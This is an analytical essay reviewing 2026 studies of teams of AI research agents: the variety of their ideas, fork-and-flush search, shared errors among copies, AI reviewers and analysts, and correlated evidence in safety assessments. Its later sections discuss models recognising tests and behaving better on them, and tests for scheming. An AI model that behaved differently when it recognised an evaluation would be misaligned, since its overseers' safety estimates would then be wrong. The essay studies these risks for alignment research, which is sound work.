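The study's appendices don't compare the variety of the 30 human ideas with that of 30 ideas from copies, which would make the study much more useful here. They do include novelty ratings from three Claude models, which judged each idea separately. On a scale from 1 to 100 for how surprising an idea would be to someone who knew the literature, people's ideas averaged 42, a random sample of the copies' ideas averaged 33, and the copies' seven winning methods averaged 36. On a similar scale for difference from earlier work, the averages were 45, 37 and 42.

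By Claude's ratings, the typical human idea was somewhat more novel than the typical idea from a copy. But scores for single ideas don't show which group had the wider range of ideas.

One example suggests that the groups' ideas overlap. For deception, the best human idea and the copies' best method were both based on training the model to stick to its honest answers when someone pressures it. They differed mainly in their refinements. Chen and colleagues chose this example to print in full, so it may not be typical.

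### Starting from human ideas

Chen and colleagues also did 30 runs in which a team of copies started from one human researcher's idea, which it had to implement faithfully before changing it or moving on. In another 30 runs, the teams chose their own direction. The two groups performed about equally well. Because both had read the same survey of human research, this shows only that one more idea didn't help, not that copies can do without human ideas.

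A smaller test on jailbreaks is closer to the April experiment. It compared three kinds of team, with seven runs of each. Some teams got no human ideas, some got one idea that all five copies shared, and some got a different idea for each copy. The teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead, but the differences could be due to chance.

The five different ideas widened the search at first. The entropy of methods across eight families began at 1.9 bits, equivalent to an even spread over 3.7 families, compared with 1.5 bits, or 2.8 families, for teams that shared one idea. The advantage disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the runs, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, which is roughly the entropy when ten of every eleven methods belong to the same family.

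### Requiring surprising ideas

Another way to widen a search is to reject obvious proposals. Chen and colleagues repeated the work on sycophancy and power seeking, but let a copy train a model only if Claude Sonnet 5 rated the copy's proposed method above 60 for surprise. They also audited the winning methods with Petri, a tool in which an AI model invents conversations to tempt the model being tested into misbehaving.

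| | Sycophancy | Power seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise, human ideas | 36 | 41 |
| Surprise, copies' best method, no filter | 39 | 42 |
| Surprise, copies' best method, with filter | 64 | 66 |
| Gap closed, no filter | 23% | 41% |
| Gap closed, with filter | 34% | 41% |
| Petri audit, with filter against without | Worse | Much safer |

The rule made the increase in surprise almost automatic. More interestingly, the copies could follow it without scoring lower on the benchmarks, so they could think of good methods beyond their usual proposals. On sycophancy, where 98% of the usual proposals had been of one kind, the less obvious methods scored higher.

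The audits are a reason not to read too much into that. On sycophancy, the more novel method scored better on the benchmarks but did worse in open-ended conversations, where it was hardly safer than the untrained model. On power seeking, the benchmark scores were equal and the novel method did far better in the audit. There was only one filtered search per failure, so it's impossible to tell whether novelty caused either result. The filter also judged each idea separately, so it could have approved 150 surprising variations on one theme.

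### Sharing results

In Zollman's models, researchers who share every result may abandon a good method too early. Chen and colleagues tested sharing by removing the forum and scoreboard from a team working on sycophancy. After 150 methods, that team's best closed 17.1% of the gap, compared with 23.3% for a team that could share. In April, too, the copies did best in development runs when each could freely browse all of its colleagues' findings in its own workspace instead of having to search a database.

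The evidence that sharing helps is weak, though. In the same series of tests, a team without internet access reached 29.4%, six points better than the team that had it. Internet access probably didn't make the copies worse at research, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that repeated runs under the same conditions varied by more than these gaps. They also didn't report whether the team without a forum tried more kinds of method, which would be worth checking given Zollman's models.

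### Why directions helped in April and not in August

Neither study compares the two results, so any explanation is conjecture. The simplest is that the April result was partly luck. The April test had one team of each kind, while the August test had seven, and the August results showed how much identical teams can differ. I would give this explanation more weight if the April gap had been smaller.

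Perhaps the most important difference between April and August is how long the copies' approaches stayed varied. In April, the directed copies kept pursuing different approaches. In August, the copies could drop a human idea once another method clearly won, and they soon converged. The August result therefore suggests that starting with varied approaches isn't enough, but it doesn't show what happens when the approaches stay varied. An operator could test that by keeping one or two copies on their assigned approach regardless of the scores.

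The form of the suggestions may matter too. The April directions were vague, and each copy worked out its own version as results came in. The August ideas were complete proposals that a copy first had to implement faithfully. They resemble the list of specific ideas that had worked badly in April's development runs, although people wrote the August ideas.

The problems may also differ. In April, the family that undirected copies preferred was apparently not the best one, so moving copies to other families could help. If the copies' usual approach to jailbreaks was already about as good as any, moving them would only delay refining it. The August copies were also a newer model and began with a thorough survey of the literature, and either could have led them to a good family without help. Under this explanation, directions are most useful when the approach the model tries first is wrong, which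 is hard to know in advance.

### Work without a scoreboard

Both experiments used problems with automatic scores. Anthropic describes the April problem as unusually well suited to automation, and most alignment problems as much less neat. The copies working on jailbreaks switched methods when the scoreboard showed that their favourite approach was failing, but copies working on a fuzzy task would have no scoreboard to learn from. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the errors of automated researchers are most dangerous on these fuzzy tasks.

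Every team also consisted of copies of a single model, so neither study can show whether a team that included models from other developers would have kept pursuing more families or found better methods. The studies also didn't include a group of people who had as long as the copies to run experiments, share results and revise their ideas.

The copies also didn't have to decide what to work on in either experiment. Chen and colleagues point out that some alignment failures are too new or too rare to have a benchmark that automated researchers could improve against. In April, the copies found new ways to train a student with a weak teacher, but people had already come up with the research programme, in which a weak teacher stands in for human supervisors.

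## Research agents that run for days: one agent repeated, and a community of 936

Most of Anthropic's copies could read one another's results, so those experiments don't clearly show how much copies diverge when each works alone. Researchers at Microsoft tested this in October 2026 by running the same agent several times on the same task, with each run kept separate. In November, another group reported on 936 agents that spent twelve weeks sharing papers and chat rooms.

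### Eight runs from the same start

In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) studied agents that write a program to solve a problem, submit it for a score and use the score to decide what to try next. The 13 tasks included packing irregular shapes into the smallest possible rectangle, solving cryptographic puzzles and locating a source of groundwater pollution from well readings. Each run cost about $60 to $1,000 in model use, and the longest lasted more than four days.

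All the runs on a task used the same model, prompt and tools, and began with an empty workspace. Their scores still levelled off at different values, and much more computing didn't close the gaps. The table gives the final scores of eight separate runs on each of five tasks.

| Task | Lowest run | Highest run |
|---|---|---|
| Packing shapes | 82.2 | 94.9 |
| Programming contest problem AHC014 | 7.8 | 59.8 |
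| Programming contest problem p150 | 109.1 | 137.1 |
| Programming contest problem p171 | 68.3 | 100.0 |
| Scheduling jobs on machines | 7.2 | 10.8 |

A low score could mean that a run was refining a good idea badly or a poor idea well. To find out which, Cai and colleagues mapped the programs by how they worked. They took up to 51 programs from each run, evenly spaced over its length. A language model rewrote each one as a plain description of its algorithm, so that shared coding style would not make two programs look alike. Several thousand times per task, the model then compared three descriptions and judged which were closest in approach. Software placed the programs on a flat map whose distances matched those judgements as closely as possible. The map reproduced 85% of the judgements that the researchers had held back, while guessing would have reproduced 50%.

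On these maps, each run mostly stayed in one region, which Cai and colleagues call an "idea basin". The eight runs on p171 settled into five basins. On AHC014, the two highest-scoring runs shared one basin and the rest shared another. The scheduling task had no clear basins, and the researchers drew no conclusions from it.

The rule that programs from the same run are closer to each other predicted just 56% of the judgements. That low figure is still compatible with runs staying in one basin, because the rule can't help when all three programs come from one run and goes wrong when two runs share a basin. A more serious limitation is that one model wrote all the descriptions and made all the comparisons, and the researchers don't report whether human programmers would have grouped the programs the same way.

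Two of these eight runs on AHC014 found the better basin. If the true rate is one in four, four runs have a 68% chance of finding that basin at least once and eight have a 90% chance, though eight runs are too few to estimate the rate precisely. Copies of one agent therefore differ enough to make repetition worthwhile. But a single run seldom leaves the basin it settled in early, so an operator who runs one copy for a week may learn little about what the model could have found.

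Early commitment also appears in a much simpler test. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), an agent handed a job to one of two helpers in each of 50 rounds, and one helper was better. Across 30 runs, agents tended to settle on one helper within the first few rounds and stay with it. In many runs, it was the worse one.

### Starting again with a clean conversation

Cai and colleagues suspected that the agent's own conversation kept it in the same basin, because an agent that rereads its earlier reasoning is likely to continue along the same lines. The software already condensed the conversation into a summary from time to time, but the runs still stayed in their basins.

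Their remedy, fork-and-flush, begins with four copies working separately. Each gets about 6% of the budget, and the copy with the best score continues alone as the leader. When the run has used a third of its budget, four new copies receive the leader's files but not its conversation, so each must work out what to do next from the files. The best of them becomes the new leader, and this repeats at two-thirds of the budget.

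Twelve branches at 6% each use 72% of the budget, and the run discards nine of them. The work that produces the final leader therefore gets only about 46% of the computing an uninterrupted run would get. Fork-and-flush still had the best average score on 12 of the 13 tasks. The table compares it with one long run and with the best of four separate runs, each a quarter as long.

| | One long run | Best of four short runs | Fork-and-flush |
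|---|---|---|---|
| Packing shapes | 88.6 | 90.7 | 94.4 |
| AHC014 | 23.7 | 20.7 | 57.5 |
| Ordering 1,000 elements | 24.6 | 26.2 | 49.5 |
| Placing relay stations | 72.59 | 72.74 | 72.81 |
| Cryptographic puzzles | 155.3 | 141.1 | 144.6 |
| All 13 tasks, rescaled | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.78 |

The last row rescales each task's scores so that the worst run gets 0 and the best gets 1. Fork-and-flush then scored 66% higher than one long run and 44% higher than the best of four. These percentages are hard to interpret because rescaling gives the same weight to a task where the score more than doubled and one where it rose by 0.3%.

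One long run did best on the cryptographic puzzles. That task was scored by the number of puzzles solved out of 200, so steady work may matter more than changing approach, and each discarded branch may have lost some solved puzzles.

Both parts of the method, clearing the conversation and branching, helped on the 11 tasks where Cai and colleagues tested them separately. One long run averaged 0.45 on the rescaled score, compared with 0.55 for clearing alone, 0.57 for branching alone, and 0.71 for both together.

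In one run on the packing task, three of the four new copies stayed almost exactly where the leader had been. The fourth copy's first program landed in a different basin, at 43 times the distance of a typical step between submissions, and the run finished at 93.9. In Hong and Page's theorem, a second copy of an agent always stops where the first one did, but here one copy in four moved elsewhere. Cai and colleagues chose this run as an illustration, however, and in some of their other runs no branch changed basins and the score improved through ordinary refinement.

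Telling copies to be different didn't help. In each later round, two of the four copies were told to choose a different approach from the one in the files, even if results got worse at first. One of these two produced the winning branch in 81 of 178 rounds, or 46%, compared with 50% expected by chance. They may still have tried more varied ideas without winning more often, because an unfamiliar approach might need more than 6% of the budget to overtake a polished one. They also had to think of the alternative themselves, whereas each suggestion in Anthropic's April experiment named a direction.

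Cai and colleagues expect runs to keep differing even as models improve, because researchers will give better models harder problems. They expect the differences to be greatest on problems at the edge of a model's ability, and tested this with three small models on a logic puzzle of adjustable difficulty. On a scale where 0 is random guessing and 1 matches a strong conventional solver, the spread between runs was greatest when a model averaged about 0.5.

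But almost any score with a minimum and a maximum behaves like this. If a run scores 1 with probability a and 0 otherwise, the standard deviation is √(a(1 − a)), which is largest at a = 0.5 even if every run tries the same idea. The test supports the claim that results vary most on problems of middling difficulty, but it isn't evidence that the ideas vary most there.

All of these tasks had automatic scores, which the software used to choose which branch to keep. The study did not include people or mix models within a run, so the five basins on p171 are the ones this model found. There may be a better one that none of its copies would reach.

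### Different routes to the same mistake

An experiment in chemistry shows that varied methods don't guarantee varied errors. In *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery*, Kim (2026) ran sixteen separate sessions of one model, giving each a week to search a database of 12,499 porous materials for the one that could store and release the most methane. The sessions almost immediately chose different methods. Some trained a statistical model to pick candidates, some ran quick, rough simulations of as many materials as possible, some worked through candidates one at a time, and one concentrated on designing new materials. They reported screening between 106 and 5,006 materials each.

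They still found mostly the same leading materials. Kim's own calculation, which the agents couldn't see, covered 2,344 structures, and each of the nine best had been reported by at least one agent. This agreement was a sign of good work, since the answer was correct.

Fifteen of the sixteen also wrongly named the same material as the best. Whoever prepared its database entry had removed some of the material's ions along with the solvent, which left empty space that looked like storage capacity. The fifteen agents' figures for the material agreed to within a fraction of a percent. At least ten noted something odd about it but treated this as the reason for its excellent performance. The sixteenth avoided the mistake only because it never examined that entry.

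If each agent had independently had even a 20% chance of spotting the defect, all fifteen would have missed it only about 3.5% of the time. So they probably missed it for a common reason. Whether that reason was their shared weights is less clear, because the agents also shared a faulty database. People who trusted the same database might have made the same mistake, and Kim had no human group for comparison. But such databases are known to contain errors of this kind, so a chemist who had met one before might have checked.

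### A community of 936 agents

Fork-and-flush and Kim's experiment both kept the copies apart. *A Society of AI Scientists*, a study led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of the research platform alphaXiv, let agents build a scientific community. It grew from one laboratory to five and then to 35, according to Maier (2026) in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. People ran the laboratories and chose the hardware, budgets and research topics, but they were not supposed to write code or edit papers. The 936 agents wrote 936 studies, posted them to a shared server and exchanged about 9,500 messages in chat rooms they had set up themselves.

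About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models and the rest on others, and 35 groups of people supplied the topics, so this was not strictly a workforce of copies. If such a community is short of new ideas, a workforce built on one model with one set of supervisors might have even fewer.

Some of the agents' habits compare well with human science. After the organisers gave negative results the same credit as positive ones, other agents cited negative results just as often, and only 22.6% of all the studies reported support for their main hypothesis. Bao and colleagues had found that models almost never propose that an effect is absent. Reporting a null result after an experiment is easier than predicting one, but the community's record suggests that this reluctance need not keep null results from being published. The agents were weaker at interpreting these results. In 68% of the 552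 abstracts with null results, they treated the lack of a significant effect as proof that there was none.

### Rigour and novelty in a blinded comparison

The organisers matched 202 of the agents' studies with human preprints from the same months, removed the authors' names and had two Gemini models rate them on a ten-point scale.

| Quality rated | Agents' average minus humans' |
|---|---|
| Claims in proportion to the evidence | +2.08 |
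| Rigour of the experiments | +2.01 |
| Detail needed to reproduce the work | +1.27 |
| Significance | −0.30 |
| Novelty | −0.39 |

Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) summed up the study as finding that agents did more rigorous research than humans but introduced far fewer novel concepts. The claim about rigor needs a large qualification because, as Maier explains, the agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured procedure for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones overall. The advantage therefore seems to come more from the first laboratory's procedure than from the agents in general, and other laboratories, human or artificial, could presumably adopt that procedure.

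The same laboratory may also have lowered the novelty score. Replications are unoriginal by design, so a sample with many of them would score low for novelty even if its authors had many original ideas. Separate novelty scores for the other 34 laboratories would settle the question, but Maier doesn't give them.

Using models as judges is also a problem, because the model judges in Bao and colleagues' study rated AI hypotheses above human ones. If the judges here had a similar preference, the true gap in novelty would be wider than 0.39 points. The judges here also read only the text of each paper, and elsewhere in the project, all 21 versions of a text-only judge failed a basic check with scrambled text. A gap of a third of a point is therefore weak evidence in either direction.

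Judges may also favour familiar subjects. Zampa (2026), who also used a model as a judge, found that papers by research agents did better in heavily studied areas. Human papers showed no such pattern, which suggests that the agents' work really was stronger there. A workforce of copies would then be weakest in neglected areas, where extra breadth would be most useful.

### New methods for continual learning

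The second comparison covered the agents' largest line of research, continual learning, which means training a model on new material without making it forget the old. It set 125 of the agents' studies against 166 papers that leading conferences accepted in 2025 and 2026.

| | Agents' studies | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting | 20% | 90% |
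| Proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method | 11% | 76% |

Most of the agents' studies stopped after identifying a problem in a small test that the agents had built. When agents and people asked the same question, only the people turned the answer into a method or benchmark that others could use.

These gaps are much larger than the one in the blinded comparison, and part of the reason must be that conferences select for novelty. Among accepted papers, the odds of introducing something new are 90 to 10, or 9. If reviewers were k times as likely to accept a paper with something new as one without, the odds among all submissions would have been 9/k.

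| How much likelier reviewers are to accept a paper with something new | Share of all submissions with something new |
|---|---|
| Equally likely | 90% |
| 4 times | 69% |
| 10 times | 47% |
| 36 times | 20% |

Selection by reviewers could account for the whole gap only if they were 36 times as likely to accept such papers. That preference seems far too strong, so some of the gap is probably real. But human researchers may never have submitted their weaker projects, while the agents published whatever they had.

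The agents also worked under limits that many conference authors don't have. They had twelve weeks at most, and most of their experiments used open models with no more than 14 billion parameters. Finding a fault in a small model takes fewer resources than showing that a new method beats the best existing one. A person also chose each laboratory's topic, so a dull topic would count against the agents, although an agent with a dull topic can still invent a method.

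Even with all these allowances, 25 studies with something new out of 125 is a low yield for the community's largest line of research. Large teams of agents have had successes elsewhere, though. In September 2026, according to MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition, Anthropic announced that a system of 950 Claude agents had made a discovery in molecular biology. In both comparisons, papers were judged one at a time, so neither shows how many different approaches the 936 agents tried between them.

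### Following an early leader

The community's organisers also ran controlled trials in which some agents could see one another's scores. Those agents converged on an early leader instead of exploring, much as Zollman's models predict for well-connected communities. Maier doesn't give the size of the effect.

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, measured something similar in populations that each ran on a single model. Each agent chose four of 48 new songs by title, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. Some agents could see how many recommendations each song already had. For each of 13 models, the researchers ran eight separate groups of 720 agents with the counts visible and the songs in random order, and another eight with the most recommended songs listed first.

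Two halves of a model's population recommended the songs in almost the same proportions when agents couldn't see the counts, but diverged when they could, each towards its own early favourites. In nearly every model, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to agents who had judged alone did. On average, the counts shifted the models' recommendations about nine times as far from their independent judgement as they had shifted people's in an earlier experiment, and about four times as far when the most popular songs were listed first.

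The comparison with humans is rough, because people in the earlier experiment listened to music and the models read lyrics. More capable models also followed the crowd less, and GPT-5 was close to the human figure when popular songs were listed first. A workforce built on the best models of late 2026 might therefore follow the crowd no more than people do.

Following the crowd is also more reasonable in research than in music, because a score is evidence about how well a method works, while a song's count shows only what others chose. Fork-and-flush backs an early leader three times in every run. This probably does little harm because new copies with no memory of the earlier reasoning reconsider the question twice.

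The song experiment suggests another remedy, which is to let copies share results within groups but not between them. Each group may become narrow, but probably in a different way from the others. This is an inference from songs, and nobody has yet compared separate groups with full sharing on a research problem at equal cost.

A related idea is to share results only at intervals. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes a system of about ten thousand agents at the company Transformer Lab. A few hundred lead researchers compete for computing time and present their results at periodic conferences. The gaps between conferences give rival approaches time to develop before everyone learns which is ahead. Some lead researchers are told to propose risky work, others to extend what has succeeded, and others to attack it.

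The first assignment was to improve the pretraining of language models, with no method specified. The agents' work converged on one method, building a model from a smaller trained one instead of starting from scratch. One laboratory reported reaching the same quality with about 30% less computing, though the laboratories that tested this don't yet agree. Asaria and colleagues haven't compared the system with an unorganised population, so they can't say whether its rules kept the search wider. Three AI judges review proposals, and the one that scores boldness gave about 12 points out of 100 less than the other two. Asaria and colleagues write that either bold proposals were scarce or the judge was too harsh.

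## Copies of a model as analysts and reviewers

After research agents produce results, someone has to judge whether the data support a conclusion and whether a study is sound. For this work, it matters more that analysts and reviewers make errors independently than that they have a wide range of ideas. Researchers have studied these judgements by giving many analysts the same data and by comparing the faults that different reviewers find in the same paper.

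### Twenty-nine teams and one dataset

In the best-known human benchmark, *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn and colleagues, 2018), 29 teams used the same data to test whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant bias against dark-skinned players, and nine found no significant effect. The estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 (slightly lower odds of a red card for dark-skinned players) to 2.93 (almost three times the odds), with a median of 1.31.

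The teams' results differed because the teams made different but defensible choices. They used 21 combinations of covariates, which are other factors an analyst allows for, such as a player's position. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *How Researchers Can Find Different Results Using the Same Data*, the analysts reviewed one another's methods before writing their final reports, so they still disagreed after a round of peer review. Someone who read one of the 29 reports at random would have had a 31% chance of reading one that found no significant bias.

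### Thousands of AI analysts

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran a similar experiment with AI agents. They used the referee data, a trial of whether AI tools slow programmers down, and American election surveys. Each agent received a dataset, a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, then had up to an hour to choose its methods and reach a conclusion. The agents ran on four models, two from Anthropic's Claude family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family, and had one of five personas:

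- The neutral persona had no expectation about the hypothesis.
- The sceptical persona's instructions described the hypothesis as implausible.
- The positive persona's instructions described it as plausible.
- A fourth persona looked for analyses that supported the hypothesis, within normal practice.
- The fifth had encouragement to "p-hack", which means trying many analyses and keeping one that gives a significant result.

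Another agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 audited the 4,946 runs and rejected a third of them as invalid, leaving 3,303. The remaining results still varied widely, and on the survey question they differed even in the direction of the effect. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed between the sceptical and p-hacking personas by 34 percentage points on the survey data and by 66 points on the programming trial.

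Telling agents to look for support changed their conclusions much more than giving them a sceptical or positive persona, which made only a modest difference. The human analysts' prior beliefs also had little to do with their results. The auditor rejected 57% of the p-hacking runs, compared with 23% of the neutral ones. An operator can therefore easily make copies disagree, but some of the disagreement will come from bad analysis.

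The auditor was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the four models it judged. It rejected 18% of Sonnet's runs and 26 to 48% of the runs by each of the other three models. Sonnet may have been the best analyst, or the auditor may have overlooked mistakes that it would have made itself. The study can't separate these explanations.

### A hundred copies of one agent

Bertran and colleagues mixed models and personas. Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) came closer to a workforce of copies in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*. They ran one agent, GPT-5.2-Codex, 100 times on each of 11 datasets. Each run included a small alteration that shouldn't change a careful analyst's answer, such as anonymous column names or a leading remark in the question. The agent answered on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes).

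One of the datasets was the referee data, so Rewolinski and colleagues had three data scientists score the 29 human reports on the same scale. On it, 86% of the agents' analyses and 76% of the human ones counted as a yes. The agents' scores formed two tight clusters, a moderate yes near 70 and a weak no near 40, while the human scores were spread more evenly.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the agents scored themselves, whereas other people scored the human reports. The hundred copies seem to have only two opinions between them, but a model may also give some numbers more often than others, in which case the clusters would partly reflect how it uses the scale.

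Running many copies did, however, show when a single run's yes was unreliable. On six of the 11 datasets, the full set of runs did not support a trustworthy yes, but a single run could have given a yes on any of the 11. For eight datasets, five to ten runs were usually enough to reach the same verdict as all 100. Asking the agent to judge the stability of its conclusion worked much less well. A second copy's estimate of how often a rerun would give a higher score had a correlation of only 0.34 with the actual frequency.

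### Why disagreement doesn't show independence

It is tempting to conclude from the scatter in these studies that copies make independent mistakes. That doesn't follow. Copy i's estimate of some quantity is

truth + b + eᵢ,

where b is an error that all the copies share and eᵢ is that copy's own error. The spread of the copies' answers depends only on eᵢ, because b moves every answer by the same amount. A large spread is therefore compatible with a large shared error, and so is a small one.

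Suppose an AI model gives dangerous advice in 12% of real conversations, and 100 copies of a research agent each estimate the rate. They all use tests that the model can recognise as tests, and it behaves better on them, which lowers every estimate by 8 percentage points. The copies' individual choices add random errors with a standard deviation of 2 points. About two-thirds of the estimates will fall between 2% and 6%, which looks like healthy disagreement. Their average will be about 4%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3.6% to 4.4%. A thousand copies would narrow the interval to between 3.9% and 4.1%, which still excludes the true rate of 12%.

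This happened in Kim's chemistry experiment, where one faulty database entry misled agents that had chosen very different methods. A shared memory could have a similar effect. In Bertran and colleagues' pilot runs, some agents recalled the published answer to the referee question instead of analysing the data.

Agreement between copies is no better a guide to whether their errors are independent, since copies that are all correct will also agree. To find out, a researcher has to give the copies questions with known answers and count how often two copies get the same ones wrong. Rewolinski and colleagues created such questions by shuffling every column of a dataset, which destroys any relationship between the columns, so the right answer is "no". Some runs still gave a strong "yes", either because the agent misunderstood statistical significance or because it relied on the most favourable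 of several tests. The study reports the distribution of scores, but not how often different runs made these mistakes on the same questions.

### AI models as peer reviewers

Peer review is a more direct test of whether a second opinion adds anything. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The journals' reviewers wrote some of the criticisms, and GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote the others.

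The AI reviewers were good individually. On average, 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms of a paper were correct, important and well supported, compared with 48.2% for the paper's best human reviewer. GPT-5.2's criticisms were less often correct (86% against 92%), but the correct ones were more often important. However, the AI reviewers repeated one another more than the human reviewers did. Criticisms from two different AI reviewers made the same point 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two different human reviewers.

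Those figures exaggerate the difference. The researchers asked each model for at most five criticisms. The models gave 4.2 on average, while human reviewers gave 8.8. A short list will mostly contain a paper's main problems, which other reviewers are likely to list too. Multiplying the figures by the length of the lists gives about 0.9 matches for each AI criticism in another AI review and about 0.3 for each human criticism in another human review, which makes the gap threefold rather than sevenfold.

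AI reviewers also overlap in the criticisms they raise. One AI reviewer raised 27% of a human reviewer's criticisms, about as many as another human did (26%). Three AI reviewers together raised 46%. If each had independently had a 27% chance of raising any given criticism, the three would have raised 61%. Part of the shortfall must arise because some problems are easier to spot than others, which would also affect three human reviewers. The three AI reviewers were different models, and three copies of one model would probably overlap even more.

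Adding one AI reviewer to a human panel looks more promising. An AI reviewer's criticisms matched a human's only slightly more often than two humans' criticisms matched each other. Of the AI reviewers' points, 26% were ones no human had raised, and about 82% of those were correct.

AI reviewers can also share a weakness that an author can exploit. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, had a language model rewrite papers without improving the science, and AI reviewers' scores rose by 0.45 points on average. Adding more reviewers with the same preference in prose would not have corrected this. The AI reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with each other and 0.15 with human scores. Human scores also predicted a conference's decisions better, but this is weak evidence that they were more accurate, because the decision-makers had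 read mostly human reviews.

### Fuzzy tasks in alignment research

Bowkis and colleagues argue that shared errors would be especially dangerous in automated alignment research, because so much of it consists of fuzzy tasks. Crisp tasks, by contrast, are ones such as proving a theorem, where experts reliably agree on whether an answer is right. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people can tell whether a picture shows a bus, even though the criteria are hard to define exactly. The dangerous tasks are those on which human judgement is systematically wrong, because training on human ratings then teaches a model to make the mistakes that people don't notice.

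One such task is deciding what an experiment implies about a future AI. Researchers can't safely give a powerful model the chance to cause a disaster, so they have to test something else, such as its honesty in a staged situation, and judge how much the result reveals about its behaviour when the stakes are real. Another such task is combining many imperfect results into one conclusion.

Tasks that look crisp also contain fuzzy choices. An agent that writes tests for misbehaviour has to decide which kinds to look for and how to make a situation convincing. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent testing for scheming, which means pursuing a hidden goal, that names its file "scheming_test.py". The name would let the model being tested recognise the test. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake. If one copy of a model has such a habit, the other copies probably have it too.

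All this work produces what Bowkis and colleagues call an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming. They worry that copies' errors may be more correlated than people's. If the people who combine the copies' studies treat those studies as independent, the assessment will be overconfident even if each study states its own uncertainty correctly. In most sciences, further experiments eventually correct such mistakes, but here the laboratory might release a dangerous model before anyone found the mistake.

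### Ten studies that share an assumption

Bowkis and colleagues describe ten studies that each provide evidence that a new model is not scheming, but all depend on the same theory of how models behave. They give no figures, but suppose each study has a 20% chance of being wrong, and any one sound study would be enough to justify releasing the model. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten studies are wrong is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If each study is wrong exactly when the shared theory is wrong, that chance is 20%.

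A small shared risk does almost as much damage. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case all ten studies are wrong, and the rest of each study's 20% risk is independent. The chance that all ten are wrong is then just over 5%, about 490,000 times what it would be if the studies' risks were fully independent. Another thousand studies based on the same theory could not bring it below 5%.

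The effect of correlation depends on how the assessment uses the studies:

| The assessment fails if | Independent errors | Fully shared error |
|---|---|---|
| All ten studies are wrong | 0.00001% | 20% |
| At least six are wrong | 0.6% | 20% |
| Any one is wrong | 89% | 20% |

The last row describes an argument in which every study is a necessary step. Correlation makes such an argument more likely to succeed, because the steps tend to hold or fail together. The worry about correlation therefore applies to studies that serve as backups for one another, which is how people usually treat the studies in a large body of evidence.

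Supervisors who know about the problem could give AI-written studies less weight. This would make overconfidence less likely, but would also remove much of the benefit of having so many studies.

### Whether people are more independent

Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that human researchers share assumptions too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, although they had little evidence for it. Ten human teams that accepted the same mistaken theory of AI behaviour would be no safer than ten copies of one model. The argument requires only that copies share more errors than people do. It is conceptual and includes no measurements of either group.

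The peer-review results support the idea that people differ more than copies of a model do, but the human advantage may be shrinking. *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) used a language model to compare the criticisms in reviews for ICLR, a machine-learning conference. When two reviews of the same paper were compared, the share of criticisms in the shorter list that also appeared in the other rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for 2027. A third review added an average of 5.5 new criticisms, down from 6.1.

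Reviews that a detector flagged as AI-written or AI-edited overlapped more than the others. But overlap between unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8% to 14.5%, perhaps because some of those reviewers had used AI in ways the detector missed. If human alignment researchers rely on the same models for advice, they will be a less independent check on a workforce of copies than one would expect from their number.

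### Varying the copies on purpose

Another reply is that an operator can make copies differ. The most relevant measurements come from *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), which gave a panel of AI agents three personas: an advocate, a domain expert and a sceptic. The panel checked whether evidence supported a claim, and the correct answers were known. Across all datasets, errors correlated at 0.86 between the advocate and the expert, 0.65 between the sceptic and the expert, and 0.52 between the sceptic and the advocate.

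By the effective-number formula, the advocate and the expert together were equivalent to only 1.08 independent judges. The sceptic added more, particularly on two of the harder datasets, where its errors correlated with the advocate's at 0.29 and 0.38. A persona that changes what an agent looks for may therefore work better than one that changes its job title. The personas spoke in turn, so they may have influenced one another, and separate copies could be more independent.

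Changing the wording of the task has had mixed results. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, gave five small models two styles of prompt for judging which of two answers was better. A model's errors under the two prompts were slightly less correlated than the errors of different models on one dataset, but considerably more correlated on another. The researchers also trained two judges from the same Qwen model with different random seeds. Their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, so however many such judges were used, they would be worth fewer than three independent ones.

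Giving copies different information may do more than rewording their instructions. *ScholarPeer* (2026) describes a reviewing system whose agents search the literature and question a paper's claims. Separate runs find somewhat different sources. Its reviews scored 0.31 for diversity, compared with up to 0.25 for other automated systems and 0.43 for human committees, which closes a third of the gap between the best of those systems and the committees. The score measures how much reviews differ, but not whether their errors differ.

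### Measuring the correlation

A laboratory that knew how correlated its copies' errors were could allow for this when combining their work. Researchers already measure such correlations between different models on tasks with known answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges supplied only two effective votes, and *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 models supplied only about two.

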